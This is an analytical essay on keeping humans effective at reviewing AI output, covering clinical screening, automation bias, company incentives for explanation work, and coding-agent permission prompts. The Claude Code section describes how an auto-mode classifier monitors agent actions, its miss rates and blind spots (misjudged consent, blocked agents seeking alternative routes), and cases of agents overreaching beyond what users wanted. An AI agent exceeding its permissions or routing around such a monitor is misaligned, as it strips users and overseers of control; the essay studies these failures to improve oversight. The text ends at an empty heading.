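# Keeping humans in the loop under production pressure: why interface and explanation work gets crowded out, and which designs hold up

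## What a human reviewer needs and how production pressure takes it away

Many AI products depend on a person to approve, check or correct their output. For example, a programmer may approve the commands a coding agent proposes, or a doctor may sign a report that a model drafted. Researchers call this work human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it. The paper treats oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. Some laws require oversight, including the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems. The people who do this work are often under production pressure, which is the push from deadlines, output targets, competition or staffing to get more done with the same attention.

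A system is useful if it does a job worth doing, and usable if the people who must work with it can understand, check and correct it. A company can measure much of a system's usefulness in a laboratory, but usability depends on the workplace, the workload and the staff.

### A screening model in Thai clinics

In Thailand in the late 2010s, Google tested a deep-learning model that detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), a report in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. The model identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result in under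 ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics where Google had installed the model. To keep accuracy high, its developers had set it to reject photographs below a certain quality. In clinics with uneven light, where nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Mozannar (2022), in *Human-AI interaction*, an MIT lecture that uses the case, puts the load at 200 patients a day, with a five-hour wait for a ninety-second examination. Slow internet connections made the queue longer. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had got through only ten people in two hours.

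Under the first protocol, when the software rejected an image, the patient had to see an eye specialist on another day, whatever the nurse thought of the image. Some nurses believed they could read blurry images that the software could not. Beede and colleagues report that, before the trial, several nurses had hoped the model would help them defend their readings to doctors who dismissed them.

Google did this fieldwork before wide deployment and acted on it. Beede (2020) reports in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside the patient's records, and the automatic referrals stopped. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 Thai patients from December 2018 to March 2020. The model reached 94.7% accuracy for vision-threatening disease, and regional retina specialists re-read every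 image as a safety mechanism. The model is now several generations old, but the fix is still instructive because it relied on specialists' time, which was already scarce.

### Gates, switches and rubber stamps

A human in the loop is a person whose approval or input the system needs before its output takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that runs by itself and can stop or correct it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. If the person does nothing, the gate blocks the output, while the switch lets it go ahead. Baum and Laux point to two neighbouring steps on an influential scale of automation. At one step the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to veto. The scale treats this difference as one more increment of machine authority, but it also means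 that a human's silence now allows the action instead of preventing it.

Production pressure therefore affects the two roles differently. When a person at a gate is overloaded, everyone else's work waits. Colleagues and managers notice, and the quick remedy is to approve faster. An overloaded person at a switch delays no one, so a lapse can go unnoticed until something breaks.

Rubber-stamping means routinely approving decisions without examining them. Someone who does this is still in the loop, since nothing happens without their click, but Baum and Laux do not consider them an overseer. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) adopt this distinction in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* and conclude that an approval step people complete by routine provides no oversight. Baum and Laux go further and reserve the word "oversight" for people on the loop, though they accept that one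 person can hold both roles. This is a proposal about terms, and much everyday usage ignores it. It is easier to accept their practical claim that a prepared person with a working switch may protect the public better than a gatekeeper who approves everything.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "fictional human oversight" to describe an organisational failure. A company can show that it has a reviewer in the process, but the reviewer lacks the time, evidence or authority to examine anything. Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

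### Five things a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. The person must be able to make a relevant difference (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), control their own attention and actions (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. To meet them, a reviewer needs information, time, competence, authority and a reason to care, all of which an employer can give or withhold.

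A reviewer needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would change. A reviewer who sees only a conclusion lacks this information, and even one with the full file can lack part of it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant. The score anchors the judge, who then selectively notices the facts that agree with it. Showing the score only after the judge has formed a view may prevent this, but it slows the decision.

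Time is probably the easiest of the five to take away, because the interface doesn't have to change. A reviewer with forty cases an hour has ninety seconds for each. At eighty cases an hour, the same reviewer has forty-five. Sterz and colleagues note that a few seconds may be too little to understand a warning, and that in extreme cases the chance to override is gone before anyone can act.

Reviewers need enough competence to catch the model's errors. Mozannar describes an experiment on skin-cancer recognition in which 155 people classified images with and without AI advice. The least experienced gained the most from a good model and lost the most from a bad one, and experts were the least affected by either. An employer who moves review work to cheaper, less experienced staff may therefore see a large improvement while the model is right. The weakness will appear only when the model is wrong,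 which is when the company wanted a reviewer.

A reviewer without authority has what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores objections by default. Authority can also shrink without any formal change. If every override requires a written justification and approvals require none, some reviewers will approve outputs they doubt. Losing choice also seems to affect how people understand their own position. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a system whose decisions ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one.

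Reviewers' final need is a reason to care, which a conflict of interest can undermine. Sterz and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who must catch unfair AI rankings but also invite only the best-looking candidates to interview. Reviewers can also lose their reason to care when they never learn whether their work matters. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students used. The tutors read at least five logged conversations a week and commented on the assistant's behaviour. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments first, so the team used them to change the assistant only once. Halfway through, seven of the eight tutors were unsure whether their comments had any effect. One found the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

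The researchers then changed the interface so that tutors could filter the conversations, share odd ones with colleagues and write to students directly. Several found the work more interesting, but at the end all eight still raised the question of impact. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot make up for a missing link between a reviewer's correction and the system's later behaviour. A study of eight tutors on one course cannot settle the matter, but the course had no sales targets or competitors, so something other than commercial pressure wore down their interest.

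### Why attention fails when the machine works well

Psychologists described much of this before machine learning was common. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed operators in process plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automated because they thought the operator unreliable, then left the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including watching the automation. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Plants tried to enforce attention by making operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

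Skill also declines. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent long periods only monitoring may become an inexperienced one, and will have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong.

A reviewer at a gate differs from a plant operator in always having another item to handle, so boredom comes from repetition rather than waiting. The logbook example suggests that this helps less than one might hope. Bainbridge's remedies also have drawbacks. If a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to work in a way and at a speed that the person can follow, even where a faster method exists. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may also need the most spending on training. A manager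 under pressure to save would find both the slower methods and the training spending hard to defend.

Later researchers called the underlying habit automation bias. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition of it as the tendency to use a machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It is most likely with systems that usually work, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can develop into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called learned carelessness.

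Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output, and it is the outcome that researchers can count. Mozannar reports figures from a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues on choosing antidepressants.

| What the participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 39.4% | 29.8% |
| Recommendation with explanation | 39.7% | 26.2% |

Without AI, the participants chose correctly 35.7% of the time. They did worse than that when the AI's recommendation was wrong, and worse still when it came with an explanation. Explanations added almost nothing to their accuracy when the AI was right. This result covers one task and particular kinds of explanation, but it shows that a company that pays for explanations doesn't necessarily get better checking.

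Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have grounds to rely on it. They offer no measurements, but hypothesize that each satisfactory use raises reliance a little and that severe failures may be too rare to lower it again.

### How pressure moves the work

Bainbridge explains why one person stops looking, and Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) tries to explain why whole organisations let it happen. It describes work as a space with three boundaries: economic failure, a workload staff won't accept, and unsafe work. Managers push work away from the first boundary by demanding efficiency, and workers push it away from the second by looking for the easiest way to do it. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and these two pressures make the variations drift towards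 the third boundary. Safety campaigns push back, but nobody knows exactly where the safety boundary lies, as Surfing Complexity's blog post on the model, *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), points out.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about excess loads, passenger numbers, time pressure, crew working patterns and the transfer of the ship to a port with a different berth all contributed to the accident. The people who made them worked in different places and at different times, each trying to cut costs locally, and none could see the state of all the other defences. Rasmussen added that after such an accident it is easy to find somebody who broke a formal rule by following normal practice. Applied to human review, this would predict that the person who approved the fatal case will have skipped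 a step that everybody skipped, and will take the blame.

Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, doubts that better tools leave people with the spare capacity that might stop the drift. Under the "law of stretched systems", organisations turn every improvement into more output or a faster pace. Woods quotes a review of military equipment from the 1991 Gulf War, which found that engineers had designed much of it to ease the operators' burden, but commanders used it to demand more of them. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going Solid*, apply the law to hospitals, which routinely run at the limit of their capacity, so a busy intensive-care unit can hold up other work. By the same reasoning, if an AI summary halves the time a reviewer needs per case, the organisation will probably assign twice as many cases.

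Rasmussen drew on accident records, and Woods on observations of workplaces after new technology arrived. Accident records include few of the organisations that resisted the same pressure, and a "law" of this kind is hard to refute because almost any busy workplace seems to confirm it. Both claims are better read as predictions. Applied to AI products, they imply that companies under commercial pressure will cut what keeps reviewers effective, such as readable summaries, honest signs of uncertainty and time for each case, while formally keeping the reviewer in place. Documented cases from software, chatbots, medicine, insurance and cars make it possible to test whether companies do this, and whether any design keeps reviewers effective when they do.

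## Who pays for explanation work inside AI companies

Explanation work means designing, building and testing whatever helps a person judge an AI output, such as a readable summary, a list of sources or a warning about doubt. Engineers call part of it explainability or interpretability, meaning techniques that show why a model produced a particular result. The accounts of Rasmussen and Woods imply that organisations under pressure will neglect this work. An argument from incentives reaches the same prediction by asking who gains from the work and who pays for it, and it doesn't assume that anyone is careless. It has five premises:

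1. A system's usefulness shows in demonstrations, benchmark scores and sales.
2. The benefit of a good explanation is an error that did not happen, which nobody sees.
3. The cost of explanation work, in design time and delay, is immediate.
4. The person who buys a system is often not the person who reviews its output.
5. When a reviewer misses an error, other people may bear the harm.

If all five premises are true, a product team with a deadline will usually spend its next free week on a new capability rather than on the review screen. Each premise has exceptions, and companies have more reason to pay for explanations where those exceptions apply.

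### Objections to the premises

Companies rarely ask their model-building teams for anything beyond accuracy and data security, according to *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2026). A team can meet both requirements without showing the output to a reviewer. But explanations sometimes determine whether anyone will use a product. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed a data scientist working on a model for intensive care units, who doubted that its users would ever want one without explanations. Where users can refuse a product, its explanations affect sales like any other feature.

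An explanation can also have a visible benefit. A bank's head of AI told Hong and colleagues that staff wanted to know why the model had refused a loan, partly so that they could find a way to approve it. Approved loans earn money, so the bank has a clear reason to pay for that explanation. But it may do little to help staff notice loans that the model should have refused. In *Who needs to know what, when?* (Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues, 2021), employees of a large technology company said that clients commonly asked for an explanation when an output surprised them. A wrong output that looks right doesn't surprise clients, so they don't ask about it, even though reviewers need the most help with errors of this kind.

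Some explanation work pays for itself by making faults cheaper to fix. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with several steps. One developer prioritized tracing the agent's actions because the team struggled to fix faults it could not reproduce. However, a log that lets an engineer find a fault can be far too detailed for someone who has ninety seconds to approve a result. Making the log readable for that person is extra work, and it may not make faults any cheaper to fix.

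The company that buys AI software often also employs the people who review its output, and it pays for mistakes as well as for the software. Professional buyers also ask for ways to check a system. One IBM developer told Lee and colleagues that clients in regulated or high-stakes settings needed a record of an agent's "each and every step".

Researchers at the software company SAP asked 107 people who use AI at work to choose between mock-up screens on which an agent helped a logistics employee load trucks (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026, *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context*). Respondents were 37.8 percentage points more likely to choose a screen if it showed the agent's status, next steps, data sources and reasoning instead of a simple loading indicator. A warning on low-confidence recommendations added 22.5 points. A button to stop or pause the agent, which a human on the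 loop depends on, added only 5.1 points, and this effect was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several features at once.

This is good evidence that business users like transparency, but weaker evidence of what companies buy. The respondents were users, including developers, consultants and designers, and some were recruited inside SAP. Nobody had to pay more or wait longer for the detailed screen, so the experiment can't show how much money or speed they would give up for it. Paimann and colleagues also report that experienced users increasingly put speed first once they trust an agent. A vendor could therefore win a sale with a detailed screen that the customer's staff later stop reading.

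Laws, contracts and reputation make the company bear some of the harm. Eleven of the 35 IBM developers ranked risks partly by the legal or financial consequences of breaking rules. But *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports that professionals in Ireland and the UK said companies often see fines as an acceptable risk. The IBM developers disagreed about who should answer for an agent's mistakes. One called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and would blame the worker if it failed. Under that view, reviewers would be blamed for a design they did not choose. Another said that an employer would not want to fire someone for what an agent did.

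### A worked example with invented numbers

A company can lose money by removing a check and see only a gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an office gives an AI system 100 tasks a day. Each task saves 30 minutes of staff time, or 3,000 minutes a day. Two per cent of the outputs contain a serious error, and each error that nobody catches wastes 300 minutes of staff time. Reviewers who only read the output catch 14% of the errors. If they also spend two minutes per task on a check, they catch 60%.

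Without the check, reviewers miss an average of 1.72 errors a day, which use up 516 minutes and leave a net saving of 2,484 minutes. With the check, they miss 0.8 errors, which use up 240 minutes, and the check itself takes 200. The net saving is then 2,560 minutes a day, 76 more than without the check. A dashboard that measures only speed includes the 200 minutes but leaves out the errors, so it shows a saving of 3,000 minutes without the check and 2,800 with it.

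Adding a count of reported errors to the dashboard could make matters worse. Reviewers who use the check find 1.2 errors a day, compared with 0.28 for those who don't. A manager comparing two such teams would see more than four times as many reported errors from the team that uses the check.

The check saves time overall when *p* × *g* × *L* is greater than *t*. Here *p* is the share of outputs with a serious error, *g* is the increase in the share of errors caught, *L* is the time lost to a missed error, and *t* is the time the check takes per task. With a 2% error rate, the check takes two minutes per task and saves 0.02 × 0.46 × 300 = 2.76 minutes on average. It breaks even at an error rate of about 1.45%.

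Suppose a better model halves the error rate to 1%, and a missed error still loses the office 300 minutes. The check then saves 1.38 minutes per task but takes two, so the office should drop it. Its net saving is 2,742 minutes without the check and 2,680 with it. Even if reviewers caught no errors without the check, the net saving from dropping it would be higher, at 2,700 minutes. As models improve, the same check becomes harder to justify, and designers have to make it faster or target it better. At a 1% error rate, it would have to take less than about 83 seconds. Alternatively, if a reliable uncertainty signal (anything that shows a user how likely an output is to be wrong) could place all the errors in half of the tasks, the office could check only those and raise its net saving to 2,780 minutes.

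A few errors that waste far more time than the rest can reverse the result. If the error rate is still 1%, but one in every hundred errors wastes 30,000 minutes and the others waste 300 each, the average error wastes 597 minutes, and the check again saves more time than it takes.

| What the office counts | Minutes saved without the check | Minutes saved with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 3,000 | 2,800 |
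| Net saving, 2% error rate | 2,484 | 2,560 |
| Net saving, 1% error rate | 2,742 | 2,680 |
| Net saving, 1% error rate, a few very costly errors | 2,487 | 2,561 |

The office would have trouble learning this from experience. With one error a day, a very costly one occurs about once in 100 working days. If the office tries working without the check for 20 days, it has roughly a four-in-five chance of seeing no such error, and dropping the check will then look like the better choice.

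In the same example, suppose that the error rate is 2% and customers bear half of each 300-minute loss. The office then counts only 150 minutes per missed error, so it saves 2,742 minutes without the check and 2,680 with it. The office gains 62 minutes by dropping the check, even though keeping it would leave the office and its customers better off combined.

### What product teams reported between 2019 and 2022

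*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) offers a partial test of the argument. It draws on interviews with about fifty people who build AI products, from roughly thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation techniques, and the others described how their organisations had used them. Most explanations went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to look for faults in a model before release. Of the eight deployments the paper lists, five served engineers and three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators who worked with the outputs.

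This pattern fits the incentive argument, but the interviewees gave mostly technical reasons. Explanations often conflicted with what experts in the field knew. Some were hard to compute while a user waited, and some could expose private data. Organisations also had no clear way to decide what they wanted an explanation for. More money would not have removed all of these obstacles in 2019.

Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, most of them data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The researchers looked for people who had dealt with interpretability or had to communicate a model's results, so companies without any such work were unlikely to appear. The interviewees used interpretability to debug models, satisfy auditors and win the trust of colleagues. One data scientist in finance described giving legal and compliance staff plots and information to defend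 a model to their superiors. As the staff's trust grew, they gave the team more freedom to choose which types of model to use.

The auditors in that case could block the model, and the intensive-care staff could decline to use theirs. This suggests a narrower version of the incentive argument, in which companies pay for explanations when the people who receive them can stop a project or a sale. Employees who approve outputs seldom have that power over the product.

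Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 30 employees of one technology and consulting company in August and September 2019. All had worked on AI for text and had explained such systems to others. The researchers did not interview clients or end users. A product manager described showing business users a chart made with LIME, a technique that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a result. The company learned that the chart didn't work for these users only when they said it was confusing and asked for a short text instead.

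Employees interviewed also worried that a full explanation would reveal too much about the company's own technology, a risk that the five premises don't include. "We never sit down and explain", one technical strategist said. The company therefore had a reason to say little even when an explanation would have required few resources.

Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) held hour-long interviews with 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers from 14 organisations for *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*. Research teams usually built a new capability and product teams then looked for a use for it, so development rarely started from what users needed. An AI team gave one designer a finished set of content labels to place on the screen. The labels meant little to users, and improving them required a lot of rework to retrain the model.

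Commercial pressure explains only part of this. The companies also had the people who knew the users and the people who knew the model specify their parts separately. By the time a designer found out what a reviewer needed, changing the model had become expensive. The more successful teams delayed their design decisions and let designers and engineers see each other's unfinished work, which suggests that a company can improve explanations partly by changing the order of the work.

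### What has changed since 2023

Later research revises the picture of the industry in these four older studies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners that appeared between 2019 and August 2025. In those from before 2022, teams mostly improvised their interpretability work. Since 2023, many studies have found companies with formal goals and requirements for it. Regulators, clients and the companies' own risk managers contributed to the change. In healthcare and finance, companies now more often assign named staff to design explanations with experts in the field. This fits the narrower version of the argument, because regulators and large clients can stop a product. Deng and colleagues also found that many practitioners still lacked training and support from their organisations.

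In news recommendation, few outsiders can demand an explanation. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and the Los Angeles Times. None of the organisations reported using explainability algorithms for any purpose. Some interviewees put this down to lack of time, problems with data systems or more urgent projects. One data scientist said that offering readers explanations is "not a way that we can differentiate" the product from its competitors.

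Other interviewees doubted that readers wanted explanations. One team had heard from only one person in the first year of its recommender, a student with an interest in the subject. Leaving out a feature that few people want is ordinary product judgement, so not every missing explanation is a result of production pressure. Three of the organisations had built dashboards for internal use, mainly to show editors what the recommender was doing. Editors, unlike readers, could overrule the recommender, and they had reason to want to check it. At one organisation, they objected after the software linked a report of arson attacks at a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day.

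Practitioners in recent studies often report haste. McCormack and colleagues held structured interviews with 15 professionals, mostly in security, data analysis and business roles. Thirteen described a rush to introduce AI without proper attention to risk, and six said they lacked the time or resources to test for bias and reduce it. One said their company had explanations of its models for internal use but did not share them with its platform's users. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), practitioners from different industries described workplaces that put speed and measurable performance ahead of ethical reflection.

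Lee and colleagues give the most detailed account of the costs. They asked each of the 35 IBM developers to rank five risks of their own product, explain the ranking, and map the causes and consequences of one risk and the controls their team had tried. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering cost of safeguards, ten competing business priorities, and nine time pressure. The developers gave more weight to risks that threatened performance, adoption or compliance. One had put off dealing with a risk close to overreliance, that the agent would exploit its users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map".

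The developers' accounts are believable and agree with what people report at other companies, but they can't establish how much explanation work a company cut because of the pressure. A developer who says there was no time may be describing a real sacrifice or giving a polite reason for dropping something nobody wanted. The sample is also narrow, since all 35 developers had already done some work on the risks of their agents. To measure the effect, researchers would need to do something like compare similar teams with different deadlines and record what each team removed from its product. Such evidence is scarce. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

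Safeguards can also make the product less attractive. Twelve of the IBM developers said they reduced an agent's performance or value, for example by restricting its tools or data access. Seven had put a human in the loop by asking users to confirm, approve or revise what the agent did. One agent, for instance, asked for confirmation before running a function that deleted policies. A request for approval probably takes less work to build than a clear account of what the action will do. It also shifts some of the work to users, who have to stop and figure out the consequences each time.

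## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by running commands on a programmer's computer. It can edit files, install packages, delete folders and send data over the network. Before taking such an action, many agents show a permission prompt, which displays one command and asks the user, the human in the loop, to approve or refuse it.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is an unusually well-documented case because the company has published figures on how users answer its permission prompts. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent stops and asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. A command that deletes a temporary file may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes a whole project.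 To answer well, the user has to work out what the command does, whether the task needs it and whether anyone could undo it.

Each prompt also interrupts work that the agent is supposed to speed up. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use such agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

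Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts, and deadlines add to it. One developer described having three hours to deliver something and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushed. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the survey probably understates how many people approve without reading.

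### From asking every time to auto mode

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%. Most commands are harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are approving prompts without checking them.

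Many users avoided the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter for a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data, so Anthropic treats the two kinds of rule as practically equivalent. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

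This resembles the drift Rasmussen described. Each rule saves the user who writes it some clicks, and review can erode without anyone deciding to abolish it. By the summer of 2026, many users had a permission system that rarely prompted them before running the commands that could do the most damage.

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. When the preview launched on 24 March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). All users could turn on auto mode from 10 July. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, and in late October Anthropic began extending that default to most of its other Claude apps. By late November, current versions of Claude Code started in auto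 mode on every plan, except for organisations using its settings for US health-privacy law. Cursor, a rival coding tool, also introduced automated review. In *Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason for it, that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

Auto mode moves the user from approving actions (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). Some users had already made this change by approving every action automatically. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and experienced users gave the agent more freedom. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by the Greek Courier, reports that experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with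 5% for new users. Experienced users may have had longer turns, with more time to interrupt, so the figures don't show that they watched more closely.

### How the classifier decides

Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without the classifier's approval, since version control usually allows the user to undo an edit. It also applies narrow permission rules, such as one allowing a particular test command, but suspends broad ones while auto mode is on. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision.

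The version of the check that Anthropic described in March had two stages. The first gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the second stage reasoned about the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
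|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduced wrong blocks from 85 to 4 in every thousand harmless actions, but it more than doubled the share of overreaching actions that got through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because frequent blocks would have brought back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove. The miss rate comes from a sample of only 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The company has since moved the classifier to a newer model.

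In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request (a proposed code change awaiting review) may not have agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. The user knows what they meant. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

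When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

### One dangerous command per session

For the August announcement, Anthropic tested how well people did the job it was handing to the classifier. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

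The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
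| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943. Adding the human to the classifier would therefore have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first, but the testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, probably because the commands it missed looked harmless to people too. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6.

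If each session contained 30 prompts and each answer took five seconds (both invented numbers), the testers would spend nearly 44 hours answering prompts, or more than seven hours for each of the six extra commands they stopped. Saving a company's production database would be worth seven hours of work. But real sessions rarely contain a dangerous command, so each catch would take far longer in practice.

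The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would predict this drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Some of the drop could come from differences between testers who get through many prompts and those who don't.

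Fatigue within the session can't be the main explanation for the low overall detection rate, because even testers who saw a dangerous command early in the session approved it about five times in six. Keeping everyone as fresh as they were at the start would have raised detection to roughly 17%. Some testers may already have had a habit of approving commands, not understood the command, or had no reason to care.

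### How far the result carries

The artificial setting gave testers little reason to care, because they were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a command had deleted a folder. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful, but also keener to finish the task. The setting also removed people's advantage over the classifier, which is knowing what they want. Without a project of their own, testers could only judge whether a command looked dangerous, which the classifier also does well. Anthropic's collection of 52 overreaching actions came partly from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people working on their own projects do catch some of them.

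The head-to-head comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The wrong-block rate of 0.4% suggests that this classifier is far more selective, but that rate comes from an earlier version of the classifier and a different set of actions.

Anthropic compared auto mode only with its existing prompts. A better prompt could state the consequence in plain words, warn when an action is irreversible, or appear only for the riskiest commands. The study doesn't show how many of the 910 approvals a clearer prompt would have prevented.

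The company was also testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories from Anthropic, adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and describes human review of every command as "the bottleneck". The pull request figure doesn't establish that auto mode caused the increase, since the busiest programmers may have adopted it first.

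These interests don't make the result wrong, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest flaws in the study to erase. But they help explain which safeguard received funding. A check that removes interruptions lets customers produce more, so it serves both safety and sales. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier's extra computation. A more informative prompt would have kept the interruption and might have lengthened it.

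Some work on the remaining human decisions continued. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic changed the screen where users can overrule the classifier so that they can't approve an action if they can't read its full text, for instance because the window is too short. In Manual mode, however, the prompt for a shell command now includes an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier would still have let through the remaining 11% of harmful actions. He asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims and wanted to run agents where they could not reach data or tools that could cause harm.

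His objection matters more if auto mode changes how much people delegate. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands, nearly eight times as many as the classifier's 116. Auto mode therefore lets through fewer dangerous commands in total unless agents using it attempt about eight times as many. Such an increase seems unlikely for one person doing the same work. But one engineer in Vorwerck's account usually runs three or four sessions at a time, and once left an agent working from ten at night until five in the morning. Woods's law of stretched systems predicts that people will use some of the safety gain to produce more output.

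### Harm in real sessions

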